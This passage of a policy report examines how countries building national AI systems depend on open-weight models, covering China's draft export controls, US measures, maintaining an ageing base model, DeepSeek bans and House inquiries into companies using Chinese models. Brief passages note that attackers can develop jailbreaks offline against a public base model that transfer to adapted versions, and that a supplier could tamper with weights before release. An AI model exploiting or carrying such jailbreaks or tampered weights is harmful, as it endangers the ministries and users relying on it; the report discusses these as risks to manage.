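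These releases help small countries less than the headlines suggest. At 4 bits per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, so a laboratory would need at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to load it. Training all its weights in the ordinary way would take about 560 such chips to hold the model. A laboratory with a few dozen chips could run Kimi K3 but not retrain all its weights.

The laboratories' reasons for publishing weights may not last. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) quotes Zixuan Li, Z.ai's director of product, as saying that the company has to be open "right now" if people are to use its models, which suggests that openness is a temporary way to win customers. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) adds that Chinese companies have too few advanced chips to serve many users while training their next models, and that open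 releases attract investment, talent and perhaps cloud customers. A company with enough chips and paying customers would gain less from giving away its best model.

A supplier can also delay releasing the weights. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July and promised the weights for 27 July, so for about a week and a half the model was available only through Moonshot's own service. A longer delay would let a supplier sell access to its newest model while national developers adapted the previous one.

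If Meta and Alibaba both withdrew, developers could still use Gemma, Nemotron and Mistral's models. But Mistral's use in national projects had stopped growing by the end of 2025. consensusdrift counts six projects that use its models, including Denmark's and Bulgaria's, and found no new ones in 2025 after Poland's PLLuM in February.

### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government began discussing limits on model exports in the summer of 2026. CNAS writes that the commerce ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models, with options up to a ban on public release. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) says officials also considered making it an offence under the National Security Law to leak proprietary model technology. About a week after these reports, President Xi Jinping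 told a conference in Shanghai to "encourage open-source", but in the same speech asked for better safeguards against loss of control.

On 16 October, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry published *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of controlled exports. Of these, 23 are in AI and the rest are in solar power and biomedicine. The draft would prohibit the export of 14 of the 40 and restrict the other 26. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated the existing catalogue, explains that nobody may export a prohibited technology under any circumstances. Exporting a restricted technology requires a licence.

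The prohibited class includes AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and large models trained on China's "core data", a legal category for the state's most sensitive information. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the class also covers agents that serve national defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. A foreign health ministry is unlikely to want any of these.

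The restricted class matters more to national developers. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which goes through the draft's annex item by item, reports that a large model would be restricted if it met any one of three conditions:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

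Kimi K3 is over the parameter limit. The models that small laboratories adapt are far below both size limits. Qwen3-32B took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, a fourteenth of the threshold. With the same 36 trillion training tokens, a model would need

$$N = \frac{10^{26}}{6 \times 3.6 \times 10^{13}} \approx 4.6 \times 10^{11}$$

parameters, or about 460 billion, to reach it. The ranking condition is harder to plan for, because it depends on what other companies have released that month. Shen (2026), in *China weighs open-weight AI’s security risks against national tech innovation strategy*, reports that GLM-5.2 ranked among the top three in the world on leading benchmarks, so a new model in its position would be restricted whatever its size.

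The obligations of a restricted model's developer depend on how the model reaches foreigners. The commerce ministry's spokesman explained the rules in Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026).

| How a foreign user gets a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Downloads weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| Downloads weights from a new public release | The developer needs a licence, which is automatic |
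| Uses the developer's own cloud abroad | The developer needs a licence, which can be automatic |
| Receives a copy for its own machines | The developer needs a licence |
| Uses an interface, app or website | Outside the controls |

Nothing in the table affects a copy of Qwen that a ministry already has. The fourth row would affect a government that wanted a Chinese company to install an unpublished model on its servers. Kazakhstan's AlemLLM reportedly began with a proprietary base from 01.AI, and a similar deal for a top-ranked model would now depend on a decision by the Chinese government.

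The draft also restricts hosted services less than weights, the reverse of what a country seeking control would want. A Chinese company would find it easiest to offer its best model abroad as a hosted service. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that this would let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while giving Beijing more oversight of technology transfers.

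The draft's effect on new public releases is debatable. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the same month, describes it as a sign of "a potential shift" in Beijing's long support for open-weight models. The ministry's spokesman presented it as support for open source, and told Xinhua that a developer could in effect export as soon as it had filed. Both can be right, because the automatic licence would make open releases easy for now, but officials could later close this route by removing a category from the automatic list. Webster points out that the government could already stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, by law or by other means, so the draft mainly adds a procedure.

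China could still use the procedure for diplomacy. The spokesman promised easier treatment for exports needed for joint work among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China proposed. A government outside the organization might wait longer than a member for help with a Chinese model.

One part of the announcement took effect immediately, requiring developers from 16 October to register before transferring ownership of a listed technology to a foreigner, licensing it for use abroad or coming under foreign control. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) adds that exports already under way also needed registration. Developers must state the recipient, destination, purpose and expected price on the form. These requirements suit a contract better than a public release, which anyone in any country can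 download for free.

DeepSeek and MiniMax were the first companies known to have registered. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster announced the registrations on 22 October. The next day, MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered the open release and overseas licensing of some of its models. The article describes the registrations as an approval, but Token Runner notes that registration is not a licence. The registrations show that the two laboratories still intended to publish, and Beijing now has a record of that intention.

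The consultation closed on 15 November. The ministries had published no amended draft or final catalogue by 28 October. The duty to register lasts until a revised catalogue takes effect, with no fixed end date. A national developer that plans to use the next Qwen or Kimi model should assume that its supplier has to notify the commerce ministry first, and that the thresholds in the draft could still change.

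### What Washington can restrict

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration came close to a general rule on exporting weights when it required permission to send those of the most advanced closed models to many countries. According to Caixin Global's *Detailed Explanation of New US Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025), foreign developers would also have needed American permission to export weights they had trained on American chips to countries such as China. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations, the figure China's draft now uses. But the American rule exempted open models, because officials judged that their economic and social benefits outweighed the threat.

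The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply. American export law generally does not cover technology that anyone can already download, so copies of Gemma and Nemotron already held abroad are as safe from US government restrictions as copies of Qwen are from Chinese ones. Access to future versions is less certain, because the US government can restrict a particular model without a general rule, as it did with its short-lived order on Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. A similar order to Google or Nvidia before a release could prevent an open model from being published.

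Washington can also act against Chinese suppliers, and some measures would affect third countries. After the White House accused Moonshot of distilling American models in July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table", Uren reports. A Thai laboratory that downloads Qwen exports nothing to Alibaba, so adding Alibaba to the Entity List would not forbid the download. The designation could still slow Alibaba's next model by making chips harder to get. In June the Commerce Department had put off adding more than 100 Chinese companies to the list, according to a trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre (2026).

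Full financial sanctions would do more. American companies generally can't deal with a laboratory whose assets the Treasury has blocked, so Hugging Face might take its models down, and an American cloud provider might refuse to run them for a foreign ministry. A ministry with its own copy and its own machines could keep using them, though its bank might object to its paying the laboratory for help.

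On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of companies that it says support China's military, according to CISTEC (2026), a Japanese centre for trade security. The Pentagon cannot sign contracts with listed companies, and from 30 June 2027 it cannot buy goods or services that they "produced or developed", according to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026). If a Singaporean company wanted to sell the Pentagon logistics software containing a Qwen-based version of SEA-LION, it would be unclear whether that wording allowed the sale, because Alibaba developed the base model and AI Singapore developed SEA-LION from it. The company would probably use the version built on Nemotron to avoid the question.

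A measure aimed at chips could have the widest effect on the supply of open models. On 16 November the Commerce Department released a rule on remote access, which is Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres outside China. CNAS's *Unpacking the Remote Access Rule* analyses it. If the rule leaves Chinese laboratories with less computing power, their next open models may be weaker or come later, even for countries that had no part in the dispute. But if Webster is right about why the laboratories publish weights now, a shortage of chips for serving customers could give them more reason to do so, which makes the overall effect hard to predict.

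### Two years without a successor

Suppose the imaginary health ministry launches its clinic assistant in January 2027, built on a 32-billion-parameter base model with an Apache licence. Soon afterwards the supplier stops publishing weights and offers only a hosted service. Two years later it starts publishing weights again.

A cutoff by the supplier has no immediate effect, because the weights, tokenizer and filters are on the ministry's servers and the licence can't lapse. The laboratory should still save its own copies of everything it downloads from the internet, including the base model, the licence text and the exact version of the software that runs the weights. Sanctions or a change of policy could remove the public copies while the ministry still needs them.

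The model's medical knowledge starts to date straight away. If a tenth of the country's treatment guidelines change each year, then after two years

$$1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$$

of what the model learned about them is wrong. The searchable store of guidelines deals with most of this, because staff can replace a document in minutes and the assistant reads the current version before it answers. Sometimes it will still give the dose it learned in training instead of the one in the document, so the laboratory has to test for that after every change.

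It can also train the model on new text. Training on 20 billion more tokens would take about 4 × 10²¹ operations, or three and a half days on 32 chips, and cost about $5,000 under the assumptions used earlier for Singapore. Clinicians would then need to check the model's answers again. The model would learn about new drugs but would not gain the better reasoning of a newer base model.

A health ministry's assistant built on an old open-weight model becomes less secure over time, even though the weights stay the same. Attackers can download the same base model and look for jailbreaks on their own machines for as long as they like. Those jailbreaks may well work on the assistant too, just as a basic jailbreak for Qwen2.5 also worked on ABEJA's Japanese version. The supplier no longer has a reason to fix the old model, so the ministry's own engineers have to add filters, retrain the model or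 remove its access to tools. These measures may be enough for an assistant that only answers nurses' questions. If it also reads email and orders medicines, the ministry may have to suspend those functions while its engineers work on a fix.

The software around the model will get security fixes from its developers, but new versions may eventually drop support for an old architecture. The ministry can then keep the old version and its flaws, or pay someone to make the new version work with the old model. It faces the same choice when chips fail and only newer ones are on sale.

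Meanwhile other models improve. In July 2026 Uren cited a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. A base that started with that lag would be 28 to 31 months behind after two years without being replaced. A ministry using a two-year-old base in December 2026 would be running a model older than DeepSeek's R1. Nurses might not mind if the assistant still gave sound advice, but they would notice that the free app on their phones was better, and some would start typing patients' details into it.

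Replacing the base model takes several months, mostly for testing. The difficult part is deciding when to begin, because in the first year the ministry can't know whether the supplier will release a successor next month or never. Waiting could save work, since a new model from the same supplier might keep the old tokenizer, although Ukraine's developers expected to adapt their tokenizer again even when moving between Gemma versions. The ministry can avoid guessing by setting a maximum age for the base model. If the limit is 18 months and a move takes six, it has to start work on another supplier's model after a year without a new release.

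Developers who chose Llama have already faced a version of this problem. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, but a year later it released its next flagship, Muse Spark, without public weights. Companies in the European Union had no licence for Llama 4, so the newest Llama they could use was version 3.3, from December 2024. A Greek team that wanted to update Krikri then had to choose between a 16-month-old base model and switching suppliers. AI Singapore already had versions of SEA-LION built on other base models, so it could stop using Llama without starting again.

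## How known origin changes official decisions and public trust

A ministry can also lose access to a foreign model because its own government bans it. Several governments, for example, restricted DeepSeek within about six months in 2025. Ferrari observes that Western measures against Chinese models have mostly targeted hosted services, because the DeepSeek app sends what people type to servers in China. The rules contain much less about copies that a ministry runs itself.

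### What the rules on DeepSeek cover

The Czech decision on DeepSeek consists of two documents. A government resolution of 9 July gives ministries and the bodies under them 30 days to stop using DeepSeek's apps, websites and programming interfaces on state-owned devices. The warning that NÚKIB (2025) issued the next day does not ban DeepSeek, but it requires operators of critical infrastructure and other important systems to include the threat in their risk analyses and take adequate security measures.

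Both documents exempt locally run models with no link to DeepSeek's servers, so a Czech ministry may run a downloaded copy of R1 on a closed machine. The exemption also requires the model's full source code to be publicly available for review. NÚKIB presumably meant some DeepSeek models to qualify, since the exemption would otherwise cover nothing. Read strictly, however, the condition could exclude them all, because weights are not source code and DeepSeek, like most open-weight developers, does not publish its training data.

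The Czech restriction applies to what DeepSeek and its affiliates provide, so it probably doesn't cover a derived model that another company made and runs. Malaysia's NurAI, for instance, contains DeepSeek's V3 but comes from a different supplier. The Czech rules don't cover Qwen or Kimi.

Other institutions can copy the rule and widen it. Charles University's *Warning relating to the use of certain “DeepSeek” products* keeps the exemption for local models but extends the ban to personal devices connected to the university's network.

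Italy blocked DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025. Expats.cz's *Czech government bans China's DeepSeek AI, warns of security risks* reports that Australia banned DeepSeek applications from government systems in February. In June, a German privacy official called on Apple and Google to drop the app from their stores, according to Euronews' *Czech Republic bans Chinese AI startup DeepSeek in government work* (2025). Several American federal agencies keep the app off official devices, and Tom's Hardware's *Czechia warns that DeepSeek can share all user information* lists restrictions in New York, Texas and Virginia.

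| Jurisdiction | What the rule targets | Downloaded weights | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | Apps, websites and interfaces on state devices | Exempt if run locally with no link to DeepSeek | Poor data protection, and Chinese authorities' access to data |
| Germany | The app in Apple's and Google's stores | Not part of the request | Unlawful transfer of users' data to China |
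| Italy | The chatbot's processing of Italians' data | Unaffected if no data reaches DeepSeek | Protection of users' data |
| Australia | DeepSeek applications on government systems | Not mentioned in press reports | Protection of users' data |
| United States | The app on some agencies' devices | House committees propose barring Chinese models from federal systems | Data sent to China, and alleged military ties |

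The reason a government gives for a rule affects what the rule can sensibly cover. Data transfer is a good reason to restrict an app, but not a copy of the model that sends no data. In June 2025 a US State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had ties to Chinese military and intelligence operations. If that is true, it raises concerns about the weights as well, because a company that works with an intelligence agency could have altered them before release.

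American purchasing rules may soon cover model weights. The Pentagon's coming ban on Alibaba's products could include its Qwen models wherever they run, and the House committees' proposal would apply to all Chinese developers.

### Three companies that chose Chinese models

Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere knew they were using Chinese models. According to Bot Mutiny, the House committees found that cost, customisation and performance close to the best models were driving such choices. In the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

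Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen. Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that the chairmen of the House committees investigating Airbnb cited this remark as the main reason for their concern. A year after the remark, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), one customised version of Qwen powered an assistant that handled about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarised roughly 250,000 support cases and calls.

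DoorDash told the committees that it had "non-trivial" deployments of 25 Chinese model families, meaning that it had spent at least $5,000 running each one. The total was therefore at least $125,000 and could be far higher, but with such a low threshold, some of the 25 deployments may be small.

More is publicly known about the checks the committees asked about than about the checks the companies made. HaystackID's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test* reports that the committees asked DoorDash how its internal benchmark, DashBench, compared a configuration of Kimi K2.6 with American models. They also asked for the company's tests for tampered files, anomalous behaviour, insecure code and data leaks. The House Homeland Security Committee says that it and its partner committee reviewed internal evaluation records, but press coverage of their report does not describe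 the results. A good DashBench score would show that Kimi does DoorDash's work well, but would not establish that its code is safe.

Airbnb runs its Qwen models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that running models there substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. This precaution does not address another objection, raised in their April letter to Airbnb, that Chinese models manipulate and suppress information (House Homeland Security Committee (2026)).

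The committees also note that the Chinese military uses some of the same model families. A July tender for a military cyber training facility required DeepSeek. Military use is weak evidence of what the weights would do on an American server, because any army can use a published model. When Chinese military researchers built ChatBIT on Llama, nobody concluded that Llama was unsafe for Americans.

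### How Cursor's Kimi base came out

Anysphere makes Cursor, a platform for writing code with AI. In March 2026 it released its own model, Composer 2, which it said was about as good as the leading American models and far cheaper. Anysphere had built Composer 2 on Kimi, a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The House report says this became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* reports that Anysphere then disclosed the use of Kimi.

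Until Composer 2 was found to be built on Kimi, a Chinese model, customers with a rule against Chinese models could not have applied it to Composer 2. Customers who tested every model instead would have been little better off, because few testers would think to mention Tibet in a coding prompt, as CrowdStrike did with DeepSeek's R1, if they believed the model was American. The discovery did not show that Composer 2 had R1's fault or any other. Kimi is a different model from R1, and Anysphere had trained it further.

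Some licences require developers to disclose the base model. Moonshot's terms for Kimi K2, for example, require the largest commercial products to display the model's name. Whether this applied to Anysphere's Composer 2 depends on which version of Kimi the company used and what it had agreed with Moonshot.

In the part of the House report that Bot Mutiny reviewed, the committees do not accuse any of the three companies of breaking a law. But South Korea's ministry could remove Naver from a contest for using a Chinese encoder, because the contest had a rule about it.

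Being open about using a Chinese base model also exposed companies to scrutiny. The letter to Airbnb quoted Chesky's public description of Qwen as "fast and cheap". The letter to DoorDash cited an X post by Andy Fang, one of its founders, according to *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which quotes experts who call the inquiry politically driven. A company that had used the same models without saying so would have given the committees nothing to quote. National developers can also conclude that disclosure invites scrutiny, which may be one reason so many projects in the CNAS index do not name a base. The committees' proposed bill of materials would reduce this disadvantage of disclosure if every supplier had to provide one.

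### Experiments that change only the label

When people distrust a Chinese model, they may be reacting to its answers or only to the word "Chinese". An experiment can separate the two by giving all participants the same model under different labels, but few researchers have run one.

*The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) reports an experiment with a final sample of 403 American adults, recruited through the research platform Prolific to match the population by age, sex and ethnicity. Each person read about a new chatbot, either "DiscoveryAI" from an American company or "ZhengheAI" from a Chinese one. The descriptions were otherwise the same. Participants rated how far they trusted the chatbot, then debated it for three rounds about government surveillance or social media. Both chatbots were OpenAI's GPT-4o, instructed to argue against whatever the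 person believed.

The label affected one kind of trust. People rated the "Chinese" model lower on human-like trust, which covers whether it seems honest and well-meaning. The usual measure of such a gap is

$$d = \frac{M_{\text{US}} - M_{\text{China}}}{s}$$

where the M's are the two groups' average ratings and s is the typical spread between individuals. Here d was 0.26, a small effect. If one person from each group were picked at random, the one who had read about the American model would give the higher rating about 57 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. With 403 people the estimate is also imprecise, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.46. Trust in the model's competence did not differ at all.

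The label made no detectable difference to persuasion. On a 100-point scale, participants moved on average from 25.4 to 35.8 towards the chatbot's position. The data were about 12 times as likely if the label had no effect on this shift as if it had one, but only 3.5 times as likely for the surveillance topic alone.

Liu and colleagues left out 40 people who failed memory checks on what they had read, such as the chatbot's name and country. The results therefore apply to people who noticed and remembered the label. The effect on trust is probably smaller in everyday use, where many people never learn who made a model.

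They conclude that labelling alone may be weak protection against foreign influence through chatbots. That seems right for ordinary users, although the experiment covered only one country and two topics. It is weak evidence about officials, who can use a label to decide whether to buy a model or which tests to run on it. No one tested the kind of label a national AI system would carry, such as "adapted by your health ministry from a Chinese model". Patients might judge such an assistant by how much they trust the ministry, China or both.

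Cheng (2026) describes an experiment in which the same model is labelled as domestic, from a rival country or international. In a related survey experiment, messages presenting technology as a national threat significantly lowered people's positive feelings towards a foreign AI system. That experiment varied the messages while keeping the system's stated origin the same.

### What surveys add

Surveys cover more countries but can't separate a model's origin from everything else people associate with a country. A poll by the research firm Public First included Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Britain, Brazil, India, Indonesia and Nigeria. The Next Web reports that respondents thought China led in AI but trusted models from their own country most. Japanese models came next, just ahead of American ones, while Chinese models drew both strong trust and strong distrust. Outside the United States,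 19 percent of respondents said they did not trust an American model.

Japan's high ranking is a reason to interpret the survey cautiously. Few people in Nigeria or Brazil are likely to have used a Japanese language model, so many of them were probably rating the country rather than its models. Some Japanese models are also built on foreign ones. ABEJA, for example, adapted the Chinese model Qwen for Japanese, and a respondent who trusts Japanese models but distrusts Chinese ones would have trouble rating the result.

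Some people in China make a version of the Czech argument. In Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?*, some interviewees preferred domestic AI because their data would stay in the country, whereas with foreign AI "you never know where your data goes". An office worker in Shanghai added that, as a Chinese citizen, she could seek protection if something went wrong. Interviews can't show how common these views are, but being able to seek protection is a sensible reason to prefer a domestic service even if a foreign model gives better answers.

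### Why downloads measure neither trust nor use

American officials' concern has not kept Chinese models out of American products. The House report says that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on the leading site for open models over the preceding year. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, cites a Mozilla report on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter were Chinese and open-weight.

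A download count records how often a model's files are fetched, not how much the model is used. An automated test that downloads a model 200 times a day adds 73,000 downloads a year and may serve no users. Airbnb could in principle download Qwen once and handle 29 million exchanges with it in a year. DoorDash's engineers downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and some of those models may never have reached a customer. Programmers who used Composer 2 through Anysphere's servers did not add to Kimi's download count.

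OpenRouter's ranking counts tokens, which is closer to real use, but it covers only one marketplace, whose customers can easily switch to a cheaper model. It excludes companies that buy directly from OpenAI or run Qwen on their own machines. A few coding agents reading large projects can also use more tokens than thousands of people asking short questions.

None of these figures measures trust. An engineer may download a model to look for faults in it, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's models, or may run it with outside connections blocked because they distrust it. Airbnb's guests may like the assistant without knowing that it uses Qwen. The people who answer polls rarely choose the models, so stated concern and heavy use can coexist without hypocrisy.

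A government that wants to know how far its services depend on Chinese or American models would learn more by asking each ministry which models it runs, how many requests each handles, what records each can open and how long each would take to replace. DoorDash was able to give the committees estimates of how long it would take to replace its own Chinese models.
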